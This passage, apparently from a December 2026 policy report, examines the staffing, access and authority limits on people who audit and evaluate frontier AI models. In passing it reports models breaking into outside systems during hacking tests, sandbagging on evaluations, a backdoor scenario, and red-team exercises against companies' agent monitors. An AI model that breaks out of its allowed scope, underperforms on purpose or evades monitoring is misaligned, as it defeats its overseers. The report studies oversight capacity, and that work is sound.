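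A budget of that size limits headcount before recruiting begins. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing power, travel or contractors. At $400,000 each, which might attract more people from companies if the pay rules allowed it, the same budget pays for 25. In practice the centre must have fewer staff than either figure, unless other agencies lend it people.

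Congress was considering more money for the centre. A bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, would make the centre permanent in law and give it $20 million a year. Obernolte told a hearing in July 2026 that he thought the centre would really need closer to $100 million. He had proposed that amount in an amendment the month before, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. OpenAI had also asked for the centre to have more money and support. If half of Obernolte's estimate were spent on staff at $250,000 each, it would pay for 200 people.

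Pay would still be a problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the same hearing that it was hard to recruit for government, and harder to recruit evaluators, who could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation much like the British one that could attract talented people for tours of duty. The US government has funded so few posts that it has not yet tested how many would come.

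The centre's recent history won't have encouraged applicants. In April 2026, the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and in November the head of the parent institute was still the centre's acting director. Staff had also left. Higher salaries would do little to attract someone who doubted that the job, or the person who offered it, would still be there in six months.

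The market does not explain the staffing losses at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA defends the government's civilian networks and helps protect critical infrastructure, and it has begun building a classified system for deciding which AI models need government scrutiny. It had about 3,400 staff at the end of the Biden administration and then lost more than 1,000, according to CyberScoop's *Trump budget boss Russell Vought open to re-staffing CISA* (2026). The government dismissed some of them and others left. Bhakta's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (2026) reports that the government cut members of the agency's red teams. Red team members have much the same skills that AI companies need to protect their models.

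Supporters said the cuts removed waste. Russell Vought, the president's budget director, also objected on political grounds to the agency's work on elections and disinformation under Biden. The people the government let go were already working for it at federal salaries.

CISA is trying to hire again. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Congress in June 2026 that the agency probably needed about 2,800 people and that he would like to add 600. The acting director expected to have made nearly 200 offers by the end of that month. Even with 2,800 people, the agency would be about 18 per cent smaller than before the cuts.

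Rebuilding may cost more than keeping the staff would have. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity academic at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, thought the government was very unlikely to attract security professionals because of how it had treated its employees. Some will apply anyway because security job postings have fallen. But federal work used to offer job security in exchange for lower pay, and candidates who no longer believe in that security will want more money or go elsewhere. A shortage that began with the government's choice to cut staff can then become a real difficulty in hiring, and it may spread to CAISI and other agencies that had no part in the cuts.

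At CISA, policy accounts for almost all of the shortfall. At CAISSI, policy is a bigger cause than scarcity, because a centre with $10 million would be small even if every qualified person in the country wanted to work there. With $100 million, the pay ceiling and the supply of experienced evaluators would matter much more.

### Calling up experts in a crisis

A government that can't employ many specialists permanently might borrow them when it needs them. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, from the Institute for Law & AI, examines this option for the United States. In one scenario, hackers steal the weights of a model that is good at biological design and spread the file online. Specialists would have to judge quickly how dangerous the model was, what could limit its misuse, and whether other companies were exposed. In another, operators suspect that a foreign state has planted a backdoor in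 an AI system that defends the power grid. They cannot simply turn the system off, because they may be under attack.

The report gives several reasons to borrow people for such events. Keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be too expensive, and probably impossible under existing pay ceilings. Knowledge goes out of date quickly, and the people with the most current knowledge work at the frontier, mostly outside government. The government also cannot predict which skills a crisis will demand, so a fixed team might have the wrong ones.

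The argument from cost is fairly weak, because Congress could afford the specialists. Two hundred of them at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, the amount Obernolte thinks CAISSI needs anyway, and Britain has just promised its institute more than that in a single announcement. The pay ceilings are a stronger reason, but Congress can change those too. The argument from up-to-date knowledge is harder to answer, since even a well-paid official loses touch with methods that companies keep secret.

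Borrowing staff is cheaper. Training 200 reservists for 20 days a year at $2,000 each per day would cost $8 million a year until they were called up.

The government's current hiring powers are too slow for securing and evaluating frontier AI models. The Institute for Law & AI identified three that could help, but even these routinely take three to six months. One lets agencies share the cost of borrowing staff from universities and non-profits but excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is. Another covers outside consultants, who may not do work that regular employees already do. The third allows a wider range of work, but the government cannot share the cost with the person's employer.

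The most ambitious remedy in the report is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts from companies, universities and non-profits in advance, train them together, and call them up for short periods. Reservists would receive pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. More modest proposals include listing the experts agencies already have and keeping contractors on retainer.

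The first difficulty in building a reserve is security clearances. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to more than a year. Clearing people before a crisis avoids the delay, at some expense, but only for those who qualify. Only US citizens can obtain a clearance, which excludes many of the country's AI experts. According to the report, rules on past drug use may rule out or discourage others, especially in Silicon Valley. A reserve would therefore have considerably fewer experts to draw on than the country has.

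Conflicts of interest are harder to resolve. Many experts hold shares in AI companies, and federal rules are meant to stop officials from profiting from their decisions. Few people would sell shares worth millions for a six-week assignment, and restrictions on what they may do afterwards could still apply when they returned to their jobs. Waiving the rules would also be risky, since a reservist who owned shares in Anthropic would have a financial interest in the findings of an investigation into a failure at OpenAI. The government could rely on people from universities and non-profits, who are less likely to have these conflicts, but there are few of them. In the summer of 2026, calling up five people from METR would have taken about a seventh of its staff.

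The most serious objection to a reserve is that companies and the government would need the same people at the same time. If thieves stole one company's weights, its security staff would be busy with the theft, and its rivals would be checking their own systems for the same intruders. The Institute for Law & AI expects employers to resist lending staff in such a crisis. Protecting reservists' jobs by law wouldn't remove that conflict, and forcing companies to release staff might weaken the defences of those under attack.

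A reserve would therefore help most when a crisis strikes an organisation with few AI specialists of its own, such as a grid operator, while the AI companies are working normally. Experts would then be available, and the obstacles would mostly be rules and preparation, which the government can change in advance. If model weights were stolen or several AI companies were attacked at once, the reservists would already be fully occupied. A permanent government team would be more useful then, because its members would have no other employer to defend.

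## Audit capacity: who can carry out the audits now promised or required

A government that cannot staff its own checks on AI companies can have the companies hire outsiders instead. In 2026 the White House got six companies to promise to do this, and Illinois required it of large developers by law. Whether enough people can do the work depends on what counts as an audit. The lightest kind takes about one person-year, and the most thorough would occupy a team all year.

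### Audits, evaluations and certificates

Brundage and colleagues define audits as a combination of evaluation and verification. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training.

Suppose a company states that its new model cannot help a beginner break into a bank's network. An evaluator gives the model 100 hacking tasks and reports that it solved 12. To judge whether the company's statement is justified, an auditor confirms that the company tested the version it released, repeats a sample of the tests, reads the record of the release decision, and asks whether staff use a stronger model that nobody tested.

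An assessor who issues a compliance certificate has the narrower job of checking an organisation against a fixed list of controls. METR's SOC 2 certificate did not prevent its March 2026 incident, because finding an organisation's controls suitable does not guarantee that every employee will follow them on every server.

An accurate audit can also mislead. If a company protects its public service well but leaves its weights or training systems exposed, an auditor who examines only the public service will badly underestimate the risk of theft. The company may also give the model a new tool or loosen a filter after the auditor has tested the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company.

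### What the White House accord and Illinois ask for

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies run internal controls on their models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" also assesses them, and an independent board committee receives all the reports.

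Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, agreed on dates with the administration on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. By then each also aims to have convened its board committee to review compliance.

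Companies will choose their auditors a month before they have the minimum standards that the auditors should check them against. Even the quickest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes a few weeks, so directors who meet in January will probably have no findings to read. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies need only signed contracts in December, so they will need most of the auditors' time later in 2027.

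The accord is vague about who may do the work. It names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, argued in a Fortune commentary that it also does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The phrase "auditor or evaluator" lets a company choose between two professions with different skills. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcement. President Trump told reporters that it was very hard to have somebody come in and examine models this complex.

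From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, so they cannot drop the commitment as they could under the accord. But nobody issues a national licence for auditors of frontier models, so the state cannot rely on one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) was still calling for an accreditation process in September.

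Employers have about a year to prepare before the Illinois date, too little time to train many people from scratch. If training takes three years, as the worked example for evaluators assumes, a junior who starts in January 2027 would become senior in 2030, the year of the third round of audits. Employers will therefore need people who are already experienced to lead the first round.

### Four levels of assurance

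Audits differ in how much confidence they justify. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, and attach rough costs to them that they describe as very uncertain:

| Level | Length | Who does the work | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One evaluation organisation or a small team | $300,000–$600,000 | Possible now |
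| 2, moderate | Several months | One or more accredited organisations under a lead auditor, perhaps with outside specialists in security or biosafety | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years, without a break | Several accredited auditors and many subcontractors | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 if large investments begin soon |
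| 4, very high | Continuous | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement and perhaps security clearances | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 on the same condition |

At level 1, the auditor tests one system and takes most of what the company says on trust. Such an audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, or an obvious gap between a company's policy and its documents. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at this level.

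Level 2 auditors gather most of the evidence themselves. They reproduce some of the company's tests, attack the model with its safeguards removed, read release checklists and interview staff in several departments. They should catch negligence and selective reporting, but probably not determined fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

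At level 3, auditors may examine any system or decision and can watch training runs as they happen. At level 4, they assume the company may be trying to deceive them, so they inspect buildings at short notice and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think governments might one day need such audits to verify compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

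The top two audit levels were not yet feasible in 2026. At these levels, an auditor must be confident of having seen everything that matters, but small acts are easy to miss, such as an employee switching off a safety feature or carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The tools that would ensure auditors don't miss such acts, including records of computing use that nobody can alter, still need research, so hiring more auditors would not have made a level 4 audit possible.

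The paper gives no head counts, but its costs allow a rough estimate of team sizes. At $500,000 a year per assessor in pay and overheads, which is plausible given METR's salaries, a level 1 audit would pay for six people for about five to ten weeks if the whole fee went on staff. The $1 million starting price of level 2 would pay for six people for four months, and the $5 million a year for level 3 would pay for ten people all year. Real teams would be somewhat smaller, because the fee must also cover computing and travel.

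### How many auditors six companies need

If audits took 15 full-time assessors at each of the six companies, they would need 90 people. That is more than twice METR's staff and equal to about 15 per cent of the roughly 600 people whom a 2025 count found in technical AI safety work.

The estimate assumes that audits are thorough, that each assessor works all year for a single company, and that nobody else demands audits. At $500,000 a person, 15 assessors cost $7.5 million a year for each company, which is closer to Brundage and colleagues' prices for levels 3 and 4 than to their prices for the levels possible in 2026.

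Real assessments have used teams smaller than 15, such as the six METR employees who gained access to Anthropic's internal tools in October. Six is better documented than 15, but METR's staff were not auditing the whole company and would have needed colleagues to check its physical security or interview its directors.

The total depends on how long the audits last and whether they overlap:

| Team at each of the six companies | Work in person-years | People needed if all six audits run at once |
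|---|---|---|
| 15 people all year | 90 | 90 |
| 15 people for four months | 30 | 90 |
| Six people all year | 36 | 36 |
| Six people for four months | 12 | 36 |
| Six people for six weeks | 4 | 36 |
| Six people for six weeks, four times a year | 17 | 36 |

The audits in the fourth row would occupy about a third of METR's staff if they were done one after another through the year. If they all ran at once, they would need slightly more people than METR employed in summer 2026. A common deadline can therefore create a shortage even when a field has enough people for the year's work.

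Repeated audits are likely. Brundage and colleagues want a deep review of each company once or twice a year, and further reviews after major releases and serious incidents. Other changes would also raise the figure of 90 people. If assessors spent a fifth of their time on training, travel and finding clients, the work would take about 113 people. If laws elsewhere brought in six more companies, it would take 180, before allowing for the time spent on those other tasks. Two things could lower the number. Nvidia is better known for its chips than for its models, so its audit may be small, and Illinois may accept work that an auditor has already done under the accord.

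Companies could share auditors. For example, a specialist in biological risks might spend two months at each company. But every company would then have to trust that person not to reveal its secrets to the next one.

Brundage and colleagues argue that rising demand can help the audit market grow, but warn that requiring more than auditors can deliver encourages corner-cutting. Suppose six companies each want ten evaluators for the same four months, and only 30 are available. The auditors could postpone half the work, fill the gaps with people who have never tested a model, or give each company five evaluators and examine less. The last option is tempting because nobody misses a deadline, and readers who see only a favourable conclusion cannot tell what the auditor left out.

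They want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent reports, at least quarterly, on how much audit capacity exists and how good the audits are. The reports would also cover whether assessors meet AEF-1, a standard under which they disclose who they are, what they examined, and what limits they faced on access and publication. Under the current accord, a company can meet its December deadline with a short, narrow assessment. The more likely failure is therefore that all six companies find auditors in time but some of the audits reveal very little.

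### Whether established audit firms can fill the gap

There are already many professional auditors. Accounting firms and security-testing companies routinely examine confidential records, and Brundage and colleagues list both, along with law firms, as possible providers of AI audits. These firms have other customers, so they depend less on any one AI company.

Their staff could do much of a level 2 audit. They know how to check whether every login to the servers that hold the weights needs a hardware key, and whether the company removed access for people who left. They can also check that the right manager signed the release checklist and that serious warnings reached the board. They are used to interviewing employees separately and comparing the answers with the documents, which few machine-learning researchers have practice doing. Penetration testers can attack the company's network much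 as they would a bank's.

Accounting firms can check whether a company followed its testing procedure more easily than they can judge the results. For example, a company's policy might forbid releasing a model that solves more than 20 per cent of a set of 200 hacking tasks, and its new model might solve 14 per cent. An auditor from an accounting firm can confirm that staff ran all 200 tasks, added up the score correctly and obtained approval. The same auditor usually can't tell whether the software around the model was too crude to show its full ability, whether the tasks differ too much from real attacks, or whether the model underperformed on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Any of these problems would make the score misleading, even if the company followed its procedure perfectly.

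Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a case in which commercial pressure overrode safety and regulators relied too much on the manufacturer's own certification. They conclude that auditors must do rigorous technical work and not depend on what a company attests.

Desai, whose firm does this kind of work, accepts that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals understand governance, internal controls and evidence. Desai thinks neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

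Audit firms are starting to combine security audits with testing of AI systems. The American accountants' body AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company now offer a SOC 2 examination together with a certificate for AI agents, based on quarterly technical tests. These tests may suit a business deciding whether an agent is safe to deploy, but finding out whether a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon takes different specialists.

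A large firm could also hire evaluators, and might pay better than a non-profit or a government. But it would mostly recruit from the same small group as METR and UK AISI, so a new audit department could leave them with fewer staff. An existing firm adds most to total capacity when its own staff do work they already know.

That could shrink the problem considerably. If each team of 15 had five model evaluators, four security testers and six people to examine governance and records, auditing the six companies would take 30 evaluators, 24 security testers and 36 governance staff. Established firms could plausibly supply most of the last two groups, who make up two-thirds of the 90. The 30 evaluators would still be hard to find, since METR listed at least 25 technical staff in November 2026 and most of them have other work.

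Desai and Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, want clearer rules on who may audit. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), Sullivan argues that a credible audit market would protect the public as well as careful auditors, whom careless ones could otherwise undercut. Desai asks for minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of audit quality.

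Both firms have a commercial interest in such rules. Schellman already sells accredited AI assurance, and requiring accreditation would favour firms that have it over cheaper or newer competitors. Their complaint about the accord is still correct, because its wording leaves the question open. Their interest matters more when someone drafts the qualifications. If qualification depended on years of experience with control audits, a firm that had never tested a model might qualify while METR did not.

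### Proposals for increasing supply

The quickest proposal is to build teams from several organisations. A lead auditor would plan the work, fill gaps with subcontractors and take responsibility for the conclusions. An accounting firm could lead and hire METR for the model tests, or an evaluator could lead and hire security testers. This makes better use of existing staff without training anyone.

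Splitting an audit between organisations can make it unclear who is responsible for what. Evaluators and security testers may each assume that the other checked who could alter the test results. Brundage and colleagues therefore want one organisation to answer for the whole audit. They also note that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings.

Universities seem a particularly promising source of audit staff. Professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students have many of the necessary technical skills, and with some extra training they could earn income and gain experience by auditing. The pool is large, but part-time auditors need so much supervision that they would be most useful for narrow, well-defined jobs.

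Some qualified organisations may refuse to carry out audits because of the legal risk. An AI company could sue over a critical report that hurt its share price, and most auditors have far less money than the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors will turn down the most dangerous systems, where outside checks are most useful. They suggest a safe harbour law that protects auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. A badly drafted law could leave nobody liable when an audited model causes harm, so they would make the protection conditional. AI companies could offer part of this protection immediately by promising in their contracts not to retaliate against auditors.

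Accreditation is slower. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements for specialities such as capability evaluation, information security and biosecurity. Organisations could gain accreditation through their certified staff and their quality-control systems. People without a certificate could still learn on the job by doing limited technical work on audits.

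A certificate gives people a reason to acquire skills and employers a way to judge a candidate whom no colleague can vouch for. It may also reduce supply at first, because some capable people will not have it. The people best able to write the standards and assess the candidates are the experienced evaluators whom companies want for audits. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a body to inspect the auditors, which would draw on the same group. If it repeated one audit in ten to check the result, it would add about 10 per cent to the work.

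The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit, mainly to keep companies from choosing their own. The fees would give new audit organisations a steadier income, which might persuade them to train staff before contracts arrive. A clearinghouse could also spread the audits across the year. If each audit took a team of six people four months, running two audits at a time instead of all six at once would cut the number of people needed from 36 to 12.

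## Binding constraint: staff compared with access, time, computing power and authority

Spreading audits across the year would let fewer people do the same work, but only if AI companies give those people access to their models for long enough. Testing a model takes staff, access, time, computing power and money for building tests, and adding more of one may not help if another has run out. A binding constraint is an input that would raise output if it alone increased.

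### How the test works

If an evaluator has six staff and one week to test a model before its release, and the company's usage limit allows enough test runs for eight staff-weeks of work, staff are a binding constraint. The evaluator completes six staff-weeks of work, and a seventh person would raise the total to seven. With twelve staff, it would complete only eight because the usage limit would bind.

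Many usage limits apply per minute or per day, so a longer window raises the total amount of testing they allow. With S staff, W weeks and a limit that supports U staff-weeks of runs each week:

work completed = the smaller of S × W and U × W

| Case | Staff-weeks available | Staff-weeks the limit supports | Work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six staff, one week | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Twelve staff, one week | 12 | 8 | 8 |
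| Six staff, one week, double the usage limit | 6 | 16 | 6 |
| Twelve staff, one week, double the usage limit | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| Six staff, two weeks | 12 | 16 | 12 |

Doubling the staff adds two staff-weeks, while a second week adds six without new hires. Staff and time are both binding constraints in the first row, but extra time adds more because it raises both sides of the comparison.

In practice, staff and usage can partly substitute for each other. Staff who can run only a few tests can choose them more carefully, and an evaluator with plenty of usage can repeat a crude test many times instead of designing a better one. So a twelfth person would probably add a little, even with the limit in force.

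The binding constraint can also differ between one evaluator and the whole field. Suppose four evaluators, each with six staff, share one connection that supports 20 staff-weeks of runs a week, so their 24 people complete only 20 staff-weeks. If one evaluator hires six more people, it may get more done, but only by using capacity that the other three would have used.

### What evaluators complained about in July 2026

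Shortly after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing, some evaluators said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Six people with three weeks have 18 staff-weeks. If the window shrinks to three working days, supplying the same hours would take 30 people, and the usage limit in the example would let them complete only 4.8 staff-weeks of work. Some steps also have to happen in order, however large the team is. An evaluator runs a test, reads the transcripts, repairs the scaffold and then runs the test again.

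Researchers also told Axios that they often share one connection to the model with other testers. The company caps use of that connection, so they soon reach the limit and can't finish large evaluations before release.

The third complaint was cost. Models now score highly on routine hacking tests, and harder tests use more computing power. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, a commercial evaluator. A client had asked it for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 40 of them would cost $2 million to $4 million, enough to fund four to eight assessors for a year at $500,000 each. The evaluator would also have to replace any flaw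 that the software's maker discovered and fixed.

One AI company told Canal that its model could simply search the open internet for new flaws. That would be cheaper for the evaluator but would shift the risk to whoever runs the software the model attacks.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. This convincingly explains the short windows and shared connections, which a company can change whenever it likes. It explains the cost of tests less well, because an unpublished flaw would cost the same under any law, although a company required to pass the test could be made to pay for it.

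The complaints are credible but hard to measure. Axios did not say how many testers had lost time or which companies were responsible, and Canal sells evaluations, so he gains if clients accept that good ones are expensive. None of the complaints was about a lack of staff, but that is only weak evidence that evaluators had enough people, since the article was about what had changed and staffing may have been tight all along.

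### Was METR short of access or of people?

METR staff have given both answers. The first came in an online discussion, where an Anthropic employee wrote that no outside body was yet able to carry out a strong audit of the company. A METR staff member replied that METR was "somewhat capacity constrained" and could not promise thorough evaluations to all the leading companies at short notice, but thought companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise. The staff member thought this was especially true of tasks that take little labour, such as commenting on a draft safety policy, working through a checklist of good practice, or placing one METR employee inside a company to observe.

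METR had no formal auditing relationship with any company at the time. According to the statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was a set of informal pilots that should not be called audits. METR did this work under confidentiality agreements and without the access a proper evaluation needs.

In an appeal for donations, Barnes called growing the team the "central constraint" on METR's research and monitoring, and said that fundraising limited hiring to some degree because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. The appeal seems to predate August 2026, when METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, according to its *Updates*. At $500,000 a person, that would pay METR's 35 staff for about four years. By then, Barnes was telling Business Insider that METR could raise the money but couldn't find the researchers.

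Staff and access can both be binding constraints because they limit different jobs. In March 2026, METR published the results of an exercise in which one staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it published a similar exercise at OpenAI, which took one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, three weeks. The two exercises took nine staff-weeks in total, which METR could have found in most years, but it needed the companies' permission. A full evaluation of a new model takes many more people, so METR can run out of staff for evaluations while still waiting for permission to do smaller jobs.

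Preparing to give an outside evaluator access sometimes uncovers a problem before the evaluator starts work. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude broke into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that its staff found a fourth case in August 2026, in a set of transcripts the search had missed, while they were gathering transcripts to send to METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

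The companies have also given METR more access, which probably explains most of the change in METR's answer. Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and to non-public information for a trial assessment, reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. If each of the four companies gave such access to a different group of six METR staff, METR would need 24 people, about two-thirds of its summer workforce. METR's shortage of staff therefore matters more as more companies grant access.

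Other evaluators may not have gained as much. The complaints in Axios came a few months after METR's trial assessment, and a company can give deep access to one well-known organisation while the rest share a connection. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with several others. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

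The Anthropic employee blamed a lack of capable auditors, and the METR staff member blamed a lack of access. Each had a reason to stress a problem that was not their own organization's fault. Each problem also makes the other worse, because an evaluator has little reason to hire people for access it may never get, and a company has little reason to prepare access for an evaluator that lacks the staff to use it.

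### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). The case, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic conceded that its models might be better at acting covertly than it believed and might recognise tests more often.

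METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. The reviewers put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk.

More staff would have helped only a little. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", so a larger team could have checked more of the argument. But it would still have worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without employee-level access. The extra material in that version did matter, because examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

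Two METR reviews give a rough idea of what deeper access adds. They cover another part of Anthropic's case, the risk that AI will automate research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that this risk was very low. The claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, and extra reviewers would have had to rely on the same survey.

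Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and a large amount of other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. It also thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The additional evidence let METR form its own view of the risk instead of only judging Anthropic's argument. Comparing the two reviews doesn't isolate the effect of that evidence, because the models and Anthropic's argument had also changed.

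METR had deep access, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about what it meant. Anthropic has far more staff than METR and full access to its own systems, so a lack of staff or access at METR cannot fully explain the uncertainty.

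The missing input was a reliable method. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report their models' scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that the discussion of auditing has got ahead of the science, because companies don't yet make standard claims about risk that an auditor could check. Hiring researchers to develop methods can help eventually, but it would not have helped a review due in October.

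What the public learns also depends on permission to publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its October assessment, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Readers can see what METR concluded but can't check most of its reasons, and adding staff at METR would not change that.

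### Authority

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that the company would give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison. Gyges thought that METR had too few staff for the task and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

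Anthropic has since given up some control over what METR publishes. It could have vetoed the October review of its risk report, although it neither did so nor redacted anything. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the six METR employees who now have internal access can publish without a veto. Anthropic can still require some redactions, and it could presumably decline to renew the agreement.

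A legal right to test models can make additional staff more useful. Suppose ten frontier models come out in a year, a government institute has enough staff to test three, and companies volunteer two. The institute tests two, and doubling its staff would not increase that number. If a law lets it test any model, it tests three, and staff become the binding constraint. Doubling the staff would then raise the total to six.

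The right to choose which models to test has some value even without more staff. If an institute can pick any three of the ten at random, each model has a 30 per cent chance of being tested, so every developer has a reason to prepare. Under a voluntary system, the company decides which models to submit and may hold back the one that most needs testing.

The United States relies mainly on cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see the top models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). With the full 30 days instead of a week, the six evaluators in the example could complete nearly 26 staff-weeks of work. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News,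 so outsiders could not tell what access the companies had agreed to.

Lawfare's article also reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. But the power to take a model off the market doesn't by itself give testers the time or internal information they need to examine it.

UK AISI has the staff but tests models only by agreement with the companies, while the EU AI Office has the legal power to insist on access but has struggled to recruit. An extra evaluator would therefore probably be more useful at the EU office, provided that it uses its power.

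Voluntary access has advantages over access required by law. A company that must admit testers may give them only the legal minimum, whereas Anthropic has offered METR desks, equipment and internal tools that few legislatures would think to require. A voluntary scheme is also quicker to set up. But a company is most tempted to restrict access when a test might delay a valuable release, which is also when the test matters most.

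Better security may reduce access under either system. In a call for grant proposals in early 2025, Open Philanthropy warned that outside evaluators already faced significant access constraints and that rising security requirements would make these worse. Measures that protect model weights from theft, such as cutting the number of people who can reach them, also restrict evaluators. Open Philanthropy offered grants of $0.2 million to $5 million for work on this and other evaluation problems, including ways for outsiders to examine a model without weakening its protection.

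The timing of tests also affects which input is the binding constraint. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing, so outside checks just before release come too late. Testing throughout training would free evaluators from the rush before a launch, but it would require a team at each company for most of the year. Staff would then become the binding constraint for many evaluators that now complain of too little time.

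### Which input binds for each employer

The table applies the test to the main employers as of December 2026. "Good" evidence means published figures, "fair" means consistent statements from people with direct knowledge, and "weak" means outside estimates or inference.

| Employer | Staff | Access and time | Money and computing power | Authority | What binds, and the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
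| AI companies, weight security up to SL3 | Mostly available for hire | Full access | Ample | Security staff may be unable to overrule product managers | Priority given to security; weak |
| AI companies, weight security at SL4 | Experienced people scarce | Full access | Ample | As for SL3 | Staff or the burden on research, impossible to separate; weak |
| METR | About 35 in summer 2026 | Deep at Anthropic, wider than before elsewhere | About $71 million raised in six months | None | Staff for the number of assessments, methods for confidence in them; fair |
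| Other outside evaluators | Small teams | Sometimes days, on shared connections | Hard tests very expensive | None | Time and usage limits; fair, but from few interviews |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff | Before release, by agreement | £66 million a year | No legal right to test | Possibly authority; weak |
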